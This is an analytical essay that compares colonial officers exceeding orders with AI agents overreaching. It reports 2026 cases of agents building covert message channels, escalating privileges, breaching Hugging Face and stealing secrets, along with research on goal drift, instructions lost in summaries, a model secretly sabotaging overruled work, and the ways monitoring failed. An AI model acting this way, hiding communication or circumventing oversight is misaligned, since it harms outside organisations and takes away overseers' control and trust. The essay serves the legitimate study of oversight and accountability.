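This evidence comes only from OpenAI, which looked for it after an incident. The model was presumably also becoming more capable as it trained, so greater skill may explain part of the rise. But OpenAI has specific examples in which probing earned a reward, and reinforcement learning should then make probing more common. The company also points out that developers sometimes want an agent to find a hidden shortcut, which makes it hard to decide what to penalise.

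Both the tsar and the grader rewarded results without checking whether the agent had stayed within its authority. A medal changes what an officer expects to happen if he does the same again. He can weigh that expectation against his orders, and he may revise it if he sees a colleague dismissed. Training, by contrast, changes the model's dispositions, so the model may exceed its authority even when no reward is on offer. Training also affects every copy of the model, whereas other officers have to hear about a medal and draw their own conclusions.

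A tendency can also outlast the circumstances that produced it. The research model was in training while the first message board existed. Soon after OpenAI wiped that board, its agents created another by writing messages in folder names. OpenAI believes the earlier training made such a channel a more obvious idea, though the agents might have thought of it anyway.

Anthropic's experiment with tasks that gave a reward only for accepting failure suggests that rewards can also teach restraint. A government could similarly have decorated officers who stopped at the agreed line, but they had no victory to report.

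### Instructions that lose influence during long tasks

Some agents drift during a single task, without further training. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested four models of the time in a trading simulation they built, which Menon and colleagues later reused. In the simulation's harder versions, the agent's lasting goal was to reduce emissions, but it had to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size and then switch back.

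The longer the agents had pursued profit, the more they tended to keep pursuing it. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed almost no drift after 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens (words or word fragments). Agents failed to sell their old holdings more often than they bought the wrong new ones.

To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with meaningless filler of the same length, and drift mostly fell. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with random text, drift increased with the number of such replies. The agents therefore seem to have been copying their past behaviour more than losing sight of a distant instruction. The researchers call this only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

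Newer models did well under outside pressure in that simulation, but agents still broke instructions in more realistic work. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave three coding agents 12 requests in a row. In one experiment, they instructed the agents to save time by skipping a repeated login check, but included code comments in favour of security. GPT-5 mini obeyed at first, but by the ninth request it broke the instruction every time. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 rarely broke it.

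GPT-5 mini was drifting towards safer software, which some users might welcome, but this was still overreach because the user had decided otherwise. Similarly, the officers who seized Manchuria believed they were serving something more important than their orders.

Prohibitions may weaken sooner than other instructions. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) reports that Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points 73% of the time at the fifth turn of a conversation and 33% at the sixteenth, but included a required reference number every time. Gemma 4 31B hardly ever broke a rule. Gamage chose formatting rules because software can check them easily, and did not test whether rules about passwords or private data weaken at the same rate.

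In *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested limits that have more serious consequences when broken. In one example, a user asks an agent to clean up an inbox but get approval before deleting anything. Many harmless exchanges later, the user asks it to resume the clean-up without repeating the condition, and the agent starts deleting. The following table shows how often GPT-5.5 completed a task while breaking a limit, across 103 scenarios that the researchers ran five times.

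| | Limit stated only earlier | Limit restated with the task |
|---|---|---|
| Short conversation | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Long conversation | 12.4% | 1.0% |

Length alone did not raise the rate here, which was just as low in long conversations when the user restated the limit. Four other large models broke limits that the user had not repeated in 9–10% of long conversations, and a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, did so in 31%.

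Even a constant risk adds up. If each opportunity to break a limit carries a risk of at least *ε*, whatever has happened before, the chance of at least one violation in *n* opportunities is at least

1 − (1 − *ε*)^*n*

At a constant rate of 12.4% per resumed task, the chance of at least one violation in six tasks would be 55%, compared with about 6% at a rate of 1%. A long record that ends in a violation therefore does not prove drift. Researchers have to show that the rate itself rose, as Gamage and Saebo and colleagues did.

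The studies disagree on what makes a task "long". Gamage found that failures tracked the amount of text in the conversation and that the number of turns hardly mattered. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found instead that performance declines with the number of dependent steps, and that shortening the text makes the decline steeper. But that study measured whether agents completed their tasks, and an agent can complete a task while ignoring a limit on its authority.

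During a long task, the summary that replaces an agent's history sometimes omits the instruction entirely. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) studied this in programming tasks with three rules against cheating. On average, about one rule was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth. With frequent summarising, the GPT models averaged 15 to 28 summaries per run.

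In records of real users' sessions, summaries omitted instructions about how to work, or what to leave alone, about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. The agents could recover much of the lost detail about the work by rereading their own files, but the instructions existed only in the conversation. For two of the models, test scores hardly changed however early the software began summarising, so an operator who checked only progress might not notice that instructions had been lost.

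A missing rule does no damage unless the agent also has a chance to break it. In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) deliberately removed the limits from agents' summaries, then gave the agents both a forbidden action that would work and a permitted way to finish the job. Across five models and ten kinds of task, the agents took a forbidden action in 62% of runs without the limits and in none with the limits restored.

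The researchers removed the limits on purpose, so the 62% is not an estimate of how often this happens in ordinary use. In another of their experiments, with six other kinds of task, even agents that still had their full instructions took the forbidden action in 9% of runs when it was available.

Frontier history has few examples of officers exceeding their orders because they forgot them. Officers on the steppe disregarded orders because circumstances had changed or because they disliked them, and they could always reread the letter. When Cherniaev marched on Tashkent in 1865, he reported that he was not waiting for reinforcements as he was supposed to, so he did not need reminding of the order.

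Reminding an AI agent of a limit can greatly reduce violations, although Mythos 5 often disregarded a reminder within three turns. Shen and colleagues used software that stored each limit separately, restated it whenever a relevant task came up and checked the agent's proposed actions against it. With this software in place, they saw no violations by GPT-5.5.

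## What the centre can see and when it can act

In late May 2026, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the improvised message board and agents reaching the internet against the rules. Agents broke into Hugging Face more than six weeks later. OpenAI did not begin shutting down the tests until 19 July.

Monitoring can stop an agent from exceeding its authority only if five things happen. Something must record the act. A person or a program must notice it in the record, understand that it goes beyond what the principal agreed to, and tell somebody with the authority to stop it. That person must then intervene before the act is complete.

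Small weaknesses multiply along such a chain. If each step worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five would work about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). A perfect log of every action would fix only the recording step, raising that figure to about 66%.

The cases broke down at different steps.

| Case | Step that failed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sind, 1843 | Telling | Napier did not forward the notes in which the amirs denied the charges against them |
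| Chimkent, 1864 | Intervening | Cherniaev announced his plan but marched before any reply could reach him |
| First assault on Tashkent, 1864 | Telling | Duhamel learned of the defeat from private letters about a month later |
| Fiume, 1919 | Intervening | Nitti had heard of the plan, but his troops let D'Annunzio through |
| Manchuria, 1931 | Intervening | Tokyo had warnings and sent orders, but could not enforce them |
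| OpenAI's tests, 2026 | Understanding and telling | Staff saw the message board but let the tests continue, and incident leaders did not learn of it |
| Anthropic's security tests, 2026 | Noticing | Anthropic had the transcripts but did not search them for real intrusions until late July |
| False tip in Philadelphia, 2026 | Noticing | Anthropic found the tip 72 days after Claude sent it |
| Lemos's database, 2026 | Intervening | Lemos discovered the loss after the agent had deleted the data |

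Frontier officers wrote most of the record and chose what to send home. The AI companies had detailed records that their agents had not written, so most of their problems arose after the information had been recorded.

### OpenAI's missed warnings

On 27 June a security tool at OpenAI reported that something was scanning the company's internal research network. According to OpenAI, responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run. They found that the agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route to other systems. The agents had made themselves administrators of that server the day before. The on-call staff still advised that the run did not have to stop.

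OpenAI has not explained this advice. The test asked agents to attack software, so traffic that looked like an attack may have seemed normal. The company also says that agents can misbehave in ways that fit neither its usual safety categories nor its security ones, so it may have been unclear who should decide.

A second alert followed on 5 July, after the server had failed. This time responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaw. One team had seen the message board in May and the on-call responders had seen it in June, but the leaders handling the July incident did not know about it or did not grasp its importance. Their repairs fixed particular vulnerabilities in the server but did not address the agents' tendency to look for vulnerabilities, and testing resumed two days later.

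OpenAI also had software that monitored agents' chains of thought, but it was not running on these tests. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, though it made this estimate after the breach, when it knew what to look for. Staff had already received an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, and another would have helped only if they had stopped the test.

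Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI's technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while its shorter summary, published the same day, says they "should have".

Warnings look clearer in hindsight, and outsiders can't tell how unusual the June alert looked at the time because OpenAI has not published how many similar alerts its staff receive or how many turn out to be harmless. But pausing a test does far less harm than a break-in at another company, which is a good reason to pause even when most alerts are false.

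OpenAI has since adopted roughly that policy. For the most severe alerts, it now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June the tests continued because nobody saw a sufficient reason to stop them. Under the new rule, staff would have to show that the alert was false before letting them continue past that limit. The company is also setting out who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it.

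### Delay and speed

A principal can halt an act only if the order to stop arrives before the agent has finished. Let *D* be the time the principal needs to respond and *T* the time the agent needs to complete the act, both measured from the same starting point. If *D*/*T* is greater than 1, the agent finishes before the principal can stop it.

On the steppe, *D* was at least two months, the time a message needed to reach the capital and a reply to come back. Cherniaev took Chimkent nine days after setting out. Even if he had reported his departure at once, an order to turn back would have arrived about seven weeks after the city fell. (This assumes that letters through Omsk, his headquarters at the time, were as slow as those through Orenburg.)

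During the siege of Tashkent in 1865, a reply would have come much closer to arriving in time. Cherniaev reported on 2 May that he was advancing without reinforcements, and the city surrendered 46 days later, about two weeks before a reply would have reached him. A telegraph line to the front would have given his superiors time to stop him, if they had agreed to do so. This fits Anderson's finding that unauthorised conquests were rarer in places with a telegraph station.

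The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked much faster. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports more than 17,000 recorded events. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes at length from a later company timeline, which gives about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July. Over those 107.8 hours, the agents averaged 163 actions an hour, or one every 22 seconds.

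The true rate was probably higher, because Hugging Face counted only the actions it could recover. The total also includes many agents working at once and their preparations on another company's servers, so it does not show how fast any single agent worked.

| Act | Time the agents took (*T*) | Time the centre took or needed (*D*) | *D*/*T* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture of Chimkent, 1864 | 9 days | At least 60 days | 6.7 |
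| Capture of Tashkent, 1865 | 46 days | At least 60 days | 1.3 |
| Hugging Face intrusion, 2026 | 4.5 days | 54 days | 12 |

OpenAI's ratio is the worst of the three, but it is not strictly comparable. The 54 days run from around 26 May, when the team first saw the message board, to the response on 19 July. About 44 of them had passed before the first action in Hugging Face's timeline. Ministers in Saint Petersburg had to wait for couriers and could do little to speed them up. OpenAI's delay was internal, and the company could have stopped the tests at any time during those 44 days.

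A fast agent can do a lot before even a quick response stops it. On 19 July OpenAI's security tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In between, the agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and digital keys, from OpenAI's cloud storage. They also took control of the machine underneath their sandbox and created a new administrator account. At the average rate of the Hugging Face attack, they could have taken about 900 actions in that time. If staff had paused them after 30 minutes, they could still have taken about 80.

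What the agents' actions achieve matters more than how many they take. One weekend at Hugging Face, the agents went from running commands on one server to administrator-level control in several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face has since arranged for serious alerts to reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

For some actions, software can remove the delay. Before an agent's command runs, a program built by Anthropic checks it for attempts to escape a test environment. If the program detects one, it blocks the command, ends the task and alerts a person. *D* is then zero, but only for behaviour that the program recognises.

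### Police patrols and fire alarms

In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz tried to explain why the United States Congress seemed to spend so little effort checking on government agencies. They distinguished two kinds of oversight. In "police patrol" oversight, the principal inspects a sample of the agent's work on its own initiative, looking for violations. In "fire alarm" oversight, the principal gives people affected by the agent's decisions a way to complain, and investigates when they do.

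McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators sensibly prefer fire alarms, which save them from wasting time inspecting agencies that are behaving well and leave much of the work of finding problems to other people. Patrols also cover only a sample of what agencies do, so they can easily miss a violation that the victims would have complained about.

Fire alarms worked badly on the frontier because the people an officer attacked usually had no direct way to reach his government. The amirs of Sind denied the charges against them in meetings with Outram, but his notes went to Napier, the officer they were complaining about. By the time the Commons debated their treatment, Britain had held Sind for a year. Other great powers had diplomats in the capital and could complain much more effectively. China also had an army behind its claim to the Ili valley and eventually got the valley back.

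Patrols were also difficult because a superior had to travel to the frontier in person. Expecting a visit could even lead agents to act sooner. The plotters in Manchuria struck early because Tatekawa was on his way, and Cherniaev may have hurried to take Tashkent before Kryzhanovskii's visit.

A fire alarm and a patrol each provided part of the evidence linking OpenAI to the attack. Hugging Face raised the alarm when it announced the intrusion on 16 July, without knowing which model was behind it. OpenAI discovered its own part only after its security tool, the patrol, detected the agents attacking OpenAI's systems on 19 July. When the companies compared notes, Hugging Face reported that it had found the address of OpenAI's package server during its investigation.

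OpenAI's disclosure then prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and it found break-ins at three organisations. According to The State of AI, the earliest dated from April, and Anthropic says two of the three had not noticed anything.

"Fire alarm" oversight relies on complaints, so it works only when a victim notices the harm and knows whom to tell. Shumer and Lemos could complain about GPT-5.6 Sol because their files were obviously gone. An organisation is less likely to notice that an agent has read or copied its data. The Philadelphia police had no reason to connect a tip in their spam folder with Anthropic. Public complaints therefore probably overrepresent destructive overreach.

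Patrols have the weakness that McCubbins and Schwartz described. Before the incidents, Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The three incidents it found in July involved six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. If a reviewer reads a random share *s* of the transcripts and recognises every break-in, the chance of finding at least one of the six is

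1 − (1 − *s*)⁶

A 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of finding any of them, and a 10% sample about a 47% chance.

### Reading the whole record

Software makes it possible to search every transcript instead of a sample. Anthropic began in July with about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It used AI agents to search them because it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly.

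The first search covered 141,000 transcripts but left out a group from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic came across that group in August while gathering material for METR, and it contained the fourth incident, from January. The evidence had been in the company's records for about seven months. Reading the first 141,000 transcripts more carefully would not have uncovered it.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs, tests unrelated to security and the logs of helper agents. Software first picked out 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) with signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those more closely and found the four known incidents again, but no others as serious.

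Finding all four again is reassuring, but four cases are very few, and Anthropic already knew what they looked like. The result can't show how many incidents of an unfamiliar kind the search would miss.

People could not have done this work. At ten minutes each, reviewing the 9.2 million transcripts would take one person about 1.5 million hours, or nearly 770 years of full-time work. Ten minutes would be far too short for a serious case, since the runs in the four incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours. A principal with this much material has to delegate the reading to another AI agent and then supervise that agent too.

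METR had this problem with a much smaller collection of about 1,300 transcripts, which it had six days to examine. Its investigators used about $400,000 of free computing credits to run AI agents that analysed the transcripts and wrote well over a thousand pages about them. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. METR thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but no human team could have covered the material in six days.

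A complete log therefore doesn't remove information asymmetry. OpenAI had the agents' messages in June, and Anthropic had the January transcript all year, but the people who could have acted did not know what was in them.

Investigators can also learn some things from a log more easily than others. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent had made every destructive request to its cloud services as a simulation, which would not carry out the request. Hugging Face could tell from the commands that this was what had happened.

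Agents' motives are harder to see than their actions. Hugging Face worked mainly from records of actions and described a single agent whose motive was to steal the test's solutions. METR could also read the chains of thought, and it found hundreds of attackers, most of which had a different motive.

But a chain of thought is the agent's own account, and a principal who believes it too readily can be misled even with a complete record, as Anthropic was when it wrote its July explanation. METR found that the model it used for analysis often uncritically adopted the agent's perspective, so the model's summaries may have been too charitable. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere also find newer models harder to monitor.

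Duhamel had a similar difficulty judging Cherniaev's assurance that he did not intend to occupy Tashkent. The assurance may have been sincere when Cherniaev wrote it. Duhamel could check it only against what Cherniaev did next, and he learned of that after the assault had failed.

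## Where military command and software deployment differ

After Saint Petersburg recalled Cherniaev, his successor used similar arguments to capture another city. A developer that finds a fault in a model, by contrast, can retrain it and replace every copy it runs, but every copy has the fault until someone finds it. Commanding officers and deploying AI agents differ in six ways that affect overreach, not all of which favour software: copying, motives, selection, punishment, technical limits and reversibility.

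### Motives

Unlike AI agents, which have no career to advance or life to protect, frontier officers often stood to gain from disobedience. Cherniaev wanted glory, Napier collected prize money, and officers who seize disputed land today often hope for promotion. Others feared an attack from across the border.

*Agents Aren't Agents*, an anonymous legal paper submitted to a 2026 machine-learning conference, holds that models have no self-preserving motives, only rules that trainers, providers and users impose on them. Kolt partly agrees. He argues that the harm AI agents do often comes from incompetence, as when a customer service agent gives wrong information in an unfamiliar situation, though he sees limited but growing evidence that agents pursue interests of their own.

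In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for models acting on other aims. In one simulation, an AI company was about to remove a model's internal representations of introspection, and the project lead had overruled the research agent's objections. In about half its runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly disabled the change and presented the work as normal. The other eleven models almost never did this secretly, but many sometimes blocked or altered the work without permission and told the team they had done so.

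The researchers built these simulations to find failures, and Gemini said in more than half its runs that it might be in a test. The results still count against the view that models only pursue assigned tasks, because Gemini sabotaged the task it had. It said it objected to what the experiment would do to the model in training, which makes it more like Ishiwara, who thought he knew what Japan needed, than like an officer seeking advancement.

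In most of the 2026 incidents, the closest equivalent to ambition was a drive to complete the task, which training can strengthen by rewarding results obtained by exceeding permissions. This drive may be easier to turn off than ambition. One Claude model gave up an impossible task every time when its instructions let it stop without penalty, whereas permission to go home would probably not have stopped Cherniaev from wanting to take Tashkent. But self-interest also restrained officers, because they could lose their careers or their lives. An agent without self-interest is less likely to exceed its authority for personal gain, but may be more likely to do so to finish a task.

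### Selection

An empire had to judge an officer mainly by his past service, and it could not rehearse the conquest of a city to see whether he would stop at the agreed line. Developers can test a model on thousands of simulated tasks before releasing it. They can also run experiments that nobody could run on people. For example, Kolt cites a study in which researchers trained models to be deceptive to find out whether safety training would remove the deception.

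This should make overreach less likely, but only if developers choose the more restrained model and their tests predict how it behaves in real use. Anthropic chose the version of Mythos 5 that asked fewer questions, and several models have behaved better when they suspected they were being tested. Customers also know less about a model than its developer does. Kolt points out that a business can't easily tell in advance whether a general-purpose assistant can do a specialised job, and that outsiders see little of how companies design and test their models.

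### Punishment

A person who exceeds a principal's authority can face personal liability for the deal, unpaid expenses, lost pay, punitive damages and criminal penalties (Desai and Riedl, *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, 2026). None of these has a clear equivalent for software. Kolt explains that fines and prison deter only those who value money or freedom, and that building such values into AI agents could backfire. An agent with its own money would have a conflict of interest with its user, and one that valued its freedom would have a reason to resist shutdown.

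The lack of a deterrent makes overreach more likely, but perhaps not much more likely than it was on the frontier, where success often protected the offender. Napier became governor of Sind, and the Japanese army decorated Ishiwara.

Responsibility therefore falls on the companies and people behind the agent. When Air Canada's customer service software promised a price the airline did not want to offer, the airline argued that the software was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal held the airline liable.

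*Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* describes two ways of assigning that responsibility. Under strict product liability, the maker pays for harm caused by a defect, no matter how careful the maker was. Under negligence, a company pays if it failed to take reasonable care, for example in choosing or supervising the agent. Strict liability protects users, who can rarely inspect or repair a model, but it exposes makers to risks from uses they can't foresee.

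Either rule gives a company a financial reason to restrain its agents. Ministers in London had no such reason in 1843, because the amirs had no practical way to claim damages from them. The incentive is weaker if the company can limit its liability in advance, and *Agents Aren't Agents* reports that providers often use their terms of service to do so.

### Technical limits

The government in Saint Petersburg could withhold supplies for an expedition, but this gave it little control once Cherniaev was in the field. Software can block a single action at any point, which is its clearest advantage over a letter of instructions.

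Desai and Riedl's argument relies heavily on application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program make requests of another. If a user tells an agent to buy blueberries for no more than $4 a pint, the agent can buy them only if the shop's system accepts the order. The shop can demand a login and a verified payment, limit the number of requests, or refuse to deal with AI agents. They argue that such controls may restrain AI agents better than the law restrains people.

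That is plausible for shopping, but less reassuring after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face with other people's credentials. A login shows that someone has the right password or key, not that its owner agreed to what they are doing. A single interface can also give an agent access to almost everything on a computer. Desai and Riedl acknowledge that agents running on OpenClaw can use the command line, and so can run any command a person could. Technical limits make overreach less likely where someone has anticipated the action and blocked every route to it, but a persistent agent may spend hours looking for one they missed.

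### Copying

Suppose an empire has 1,000 officers, and each independently has a 1% chance of being willing to defy orders. On average, ten will be willing, and it is almost certain that at least one will be. Now suppose a company runs 1,000 identical copies of a model, and there is a 1% chance that the model has an equivalent flaw. The expected number of flawed agents is still ten, but there is a 99% chance that none of the copies has the flaw and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do.

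Real copies differ more than this, because they receive different tasks and their output varies even on the same task. A few of OpenAI's agents refused to attack Hugging Face. But most of the agents that had already spent hours on the message board took part, and nearly all the attackers ran on the same model.

Copies of one AI model also vary less than people do, so one of them is less likely to expose a plot. The plan to invade Manchuria leaked to Tokyo, whereas METR found no agent that tried to alert a human to the attack on Hugging Face.

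Copying therefore makes simultaneous overreach by many agents much more likely, though it doesn't make any one agent more likely to overreach. It also makes correction faster, since a developer can fix one model, while an army would have to discipline 1,000 officers. But the fix may be incomplete. Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5 in Anthropic's tests but still took severely harmful actions in a third of its runs. A developer that has published a model's weights also can't recall the copies that other people run.

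### Reversibility

A developer can withdraw a model, but that does not undo what the model did. A company can restore a deleted database from a backup and replace a stolen password, but once a stranger has read a customer's medical history, the company cannot make it private again. Similarly, Russia returned the Ili valley after about a decade, but this did not reverse the deaths there.

An operator who can easily restore the previous state is under much less pressure to accept an agent's fait accompli. This limits the damage but does not make the agent less likely to overreach. It could even lead to more overreach if operators who trust their backups give agents wider access.

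Desai and Riedl suggest that an agent should explain its plan before doing anything irreversible. In their example, a user tells an agent to get an urgent document to another city by 9 a.m., and the agent chooses a $150 courier when others charge $100 and $75. The choice is probably within the agent's implied authority, since the user stressed urgency and set no price limit, but an explanation beforehand would let the user set one. This safeguard works only if the agent does stop to explain. OpenAI's Operator, an early web-browsing agent, was supposed to ask before any significant action, yet it bought a *Washington Post* reporter a dozen eggs for $31.43 without asking.

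### Mission command and narrow permissions

Many modern armies deliberately give subordinates freedom through mission command, which the Prussian army developed in the nineteenth century. A commander tells subordinates what to achieve and why, but largely leaves the method to them. If a captain has orders to cross a bridge and finds it destroyed, he can look for a ford without waiting for new orders, because he knows the purpose was to get behind the enemy.

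Mission command does not let the captain choose a different purpose. Cherniaev could argue that taking Chimkent served the government's plan to join and secure its frontier. Ishiwara could not argue that seizing Manchuria served his government's plans, because he wanted its resources for a war his government had not decided to fight.

American agency law gives agents a similar freedom. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), from an influential summary of that law, bases actual authority on what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants, and ends that authority when changed circumstances should make the agent realise the principal would no longer agree. New circumstances can therefore justify a new method, but they can also take authority away, so the captain should stop looking for a ford if he hears that a ceasefire has begun.

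Narrow permissions for software are almost the opposite of mission command. The operator decides in advance which actions the agent may take, and the agent can't take others even when they would clearly help. If a faulty update takes down an online shop at 3 a.m., an agent with read-only access can identify the update but can't remove it, so the shop stays closed until an engineer wakes up. An agent with full access could reopen the shop in a minute, but if it removed the wrong update, it might erase the night's orders.

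Let *q* be the chance that a task needs an action outside the narrow permissions, and *B* the benefit of taking it at once. Let *p* be the added chance that wider access leads to a harmful mistake or overreach, and *H* the cost of that harm. Wider access is worth giving only if

*qB* > *pH*

For illustration, suppose *q* is 5%, *B* is $2,000, *p* is 0.1% and *H* is $200,000. On average, wider access then gains $100 and loses $200 per task, so the operator should keep the permissions narrow. If good backups cut *H* to $50,000, the average loss falls to $50 and wider access becomes worthwhile.

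Armies accept this kind of risk partly because a subordinate under fire may have no time or means to ask. An AI agent can usually send a question at once, although someone has to be available to answer it, and users who receive too many permission prompts may stop reading them. Armies also spend years teaching officers how their commanders think. The tests on Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 suggest that explaining a situation to an agent restrains it much less than an explicit prohibition does. Mission command for software would therefore need to set firm boundaries as well as state a purpose, and give agents freedom within an area where mistakes are easy to undo.

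### Ratification in agency law

Britain accepted an act it had not authorised when it kept Sind. The law allows private principals to do the same under certain conditions. DeMott's *Ratification* explains that a principal who ratifies an agent's unauthorised act is bound as if the agent had been authorised at the time. DeMott compares this right to an option, because the principal can wait to see whether the deal has turned out well before deciding whether to ratify.

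To ratify an act, the principal has to know the material facts and consent to that particular act. In a Colorado case that DeMott describes, a lawyer settled an injured client's claim for $25,000 without permission, cashed the cheque and disappeared. The client recovered the same sum from a fund that compensates victims of dishonest lawyers, and the insurer argued that he had accepted the settlement by doing so. The court held that taking the fund's money did not clearly amount to ratification.

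A principal can also ratify an unauthorised act without saying so. Under Justia's *CACI No. 3710. Ratification* (2003), a California jury instruction, jurors may infer approval if the principal voluntarily keeps the benefits of the act after learning of it. In most legal systems, a principal cannot keep the attractive terms of a deal and reject the rest. A principal who ratifies also becomes liable for the means the agent used, such as lies told to the other party.

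Ratification usually frees the agent from the principal's claims. In the United States, however, the agent remains liable if the principal ratified only to avoid a loss. If an agent lends out the principal's money without authority and the borrower goes bankrupt, the principal can claim a share of the borrower's assets and still hold the agent responsible. In a rough political equivalent, ministers kept Sind because abandoning it seemed worse, but Ellenborough still lost his post.

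These rules may not apply directly to an AI agent. Under the Restatement, an agent must be a legal person, such as an individual or a company. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third, Agency* describes a dispute over unlawful text messages in which a federal appeals court also limited whose acts a principal can ratify. LiveLaw's *Law Of Agency And AI Agent* suggests that Indian courts might still find ratification if an AI agent bought shares without permission and its user knowingly kept the benefit. A court could often reach a similar result by treating the software as the user's tool.

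### When a company keeps the result

People probably accept small overreaches routinely. If a user asks an agent only to list duplicate entries in a database and it also deletes them correctly, the user may well be pleased. A company may also accept a mistake because it would lose too much goodwill by reversing it. Desai and Riedl mention a business owner whose AI software quoted customers the wrong prices. He honoured those prices and kept testing the software to prevent further errors.

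Other results are worthless or dangerous to keep. When agents obtained scores by breaking into another company, OpenAI could not use those scores to measure how well the agents exploited the specified flaws. Keeping stolen data would also expose a company to lawsuits and angry customers, much as keeping seized territory exposed a government to geopolitical risk.

The pressures that led governments to keep territory are mostly weaker for companies. A company can often discard an agent's work and run the task again for little money, although this gets harder once other people have built on the result. Soldiers' deaths and public celebration made territory hard to give up, but neither applies to an agent's work. A company embarrassed by an overreach is more likely to be tempted to hide it than to keep what the agent produced. It could still face commercial pressure to keep the work if an unauthorised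 shortcut finished a product just before its launch.

An officer who saw his government keep a colleague's conquest could expect it to treat his own the same way. An AI agent usually learns nothing from a user's decision to keep its unauthorised work, unless that decision becomes part of its training or instructions.

Companies may also keep results without knowing how the agent obtained them. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, another jury instruction, requires a conscious decision with full knowledge of the relevant events. A company that never reads its agents' logs might therefore avoid ratifying anything. On its own, this rule would discourage companies from checking the logs, but liability for negligent supervision gives them a reason to check.

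### One agent with several principals

Cherniaev had several superiors who wanted different things, although the tsar could overrule them all. An AI agent may serve a developer that trained the model, an operator that built a product around it and a user who gives it a task. *Agents Aren't Agents* argues that such an agent can't be wholly loyal to the user, because the developer and operator also control what it does. A traveller who books a flight through an airline's AI agent, for example, may legally be a third party dealing with the airline's representative.

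Developers rank instructions in advance to try to settle conflicts between them. Desai and Riedl describe OpenAI's February 2025 rules, which put the company's own instructions first, then those of the business using the model, then the user's. The government in Saint Petersburg never ranked Cherniaev's instructions about Tashkent this clearly.

A ranking makes the agent more predictable, but it doesn't protect the user at the bottom. Desai and Riedl imagine someone who asks an agent to buy a particular record player for under $450. The agent pays $350, although another shop sells the same model for $300, because its operator earns a commission from the more expensive shop. The operator has authorised the purchase and the price is within the user's budget, but the user would have objected to the reason for the choice. Whether the agent overreached depends on whose authorisation matters.

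Under the Restatement, an agent acting for several principals in a deal between them has to tell each one about the others and disclose facts that would affect their judgement. Desai and Riedl want developers to add loyalty and disclosure to the values they already train into models, which would require an agent to avoid such conflicts of interest.

Complete loyalty to the user would also be dangerous. *Agents Aren't Agents* borrows the term "AI henchmen" for agents that obey one person even when the orders are illegal or harmful. An agent's loyalty is therefore partly divided on purpose, because a developer's restrictions can protect people whom the user would be willing to harm. Kolt argues that an agent should also consider people who are not its principals, which would protect them but give the agent more conflicts to resolve.

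### Does principal-agent theory fit AI?

The economist Robin Hanson used principal-agent theory to dispute the AI researcher Paul Christiano's prediction of AI systems that seek influence until people can no longer regain control. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Hanson replied that this fear does not match what economists have found about agency failures. Economists usually measure the cost of such failures as agency rents, the extra gain an agent makes because the principal can't monitor it perfectly.

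*And the AI would have got away with it too, if* objects that agents betray their principals when they can escape punishment. Hanson's argument therefore holds only if institutions or rivals can stop powerful AI agents from abusing their position, and the economic literature on human agents can't show that they can.

In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, Carlier and Davidson (2020) accept that the two problems are similar but doubt that results carry over easily. Economists' models rarely include an agent more intelligent than its principal, and small changes in the models' assumptions can change the results. Agency rents are also too narrow a measure, because delegation is only one part of the scenarios that worry AI researchers.

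The invasion of Manchuria supports that last criticism. The Japanese government lost control of whether the country went to war, a harm very different from overpaying an agent. But the Kwantung Army had thousands of armed men and allies in Tokyo, so its success does not show that AI agents could do the same.

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* is more favourable, arguing that economists had already defined behaviour for which AI researchers have recently invented terms, such as an agent hiding its aims and waiting to act on them. The existing definitions could help researchers design safeguards, but established remedies may not work on software.

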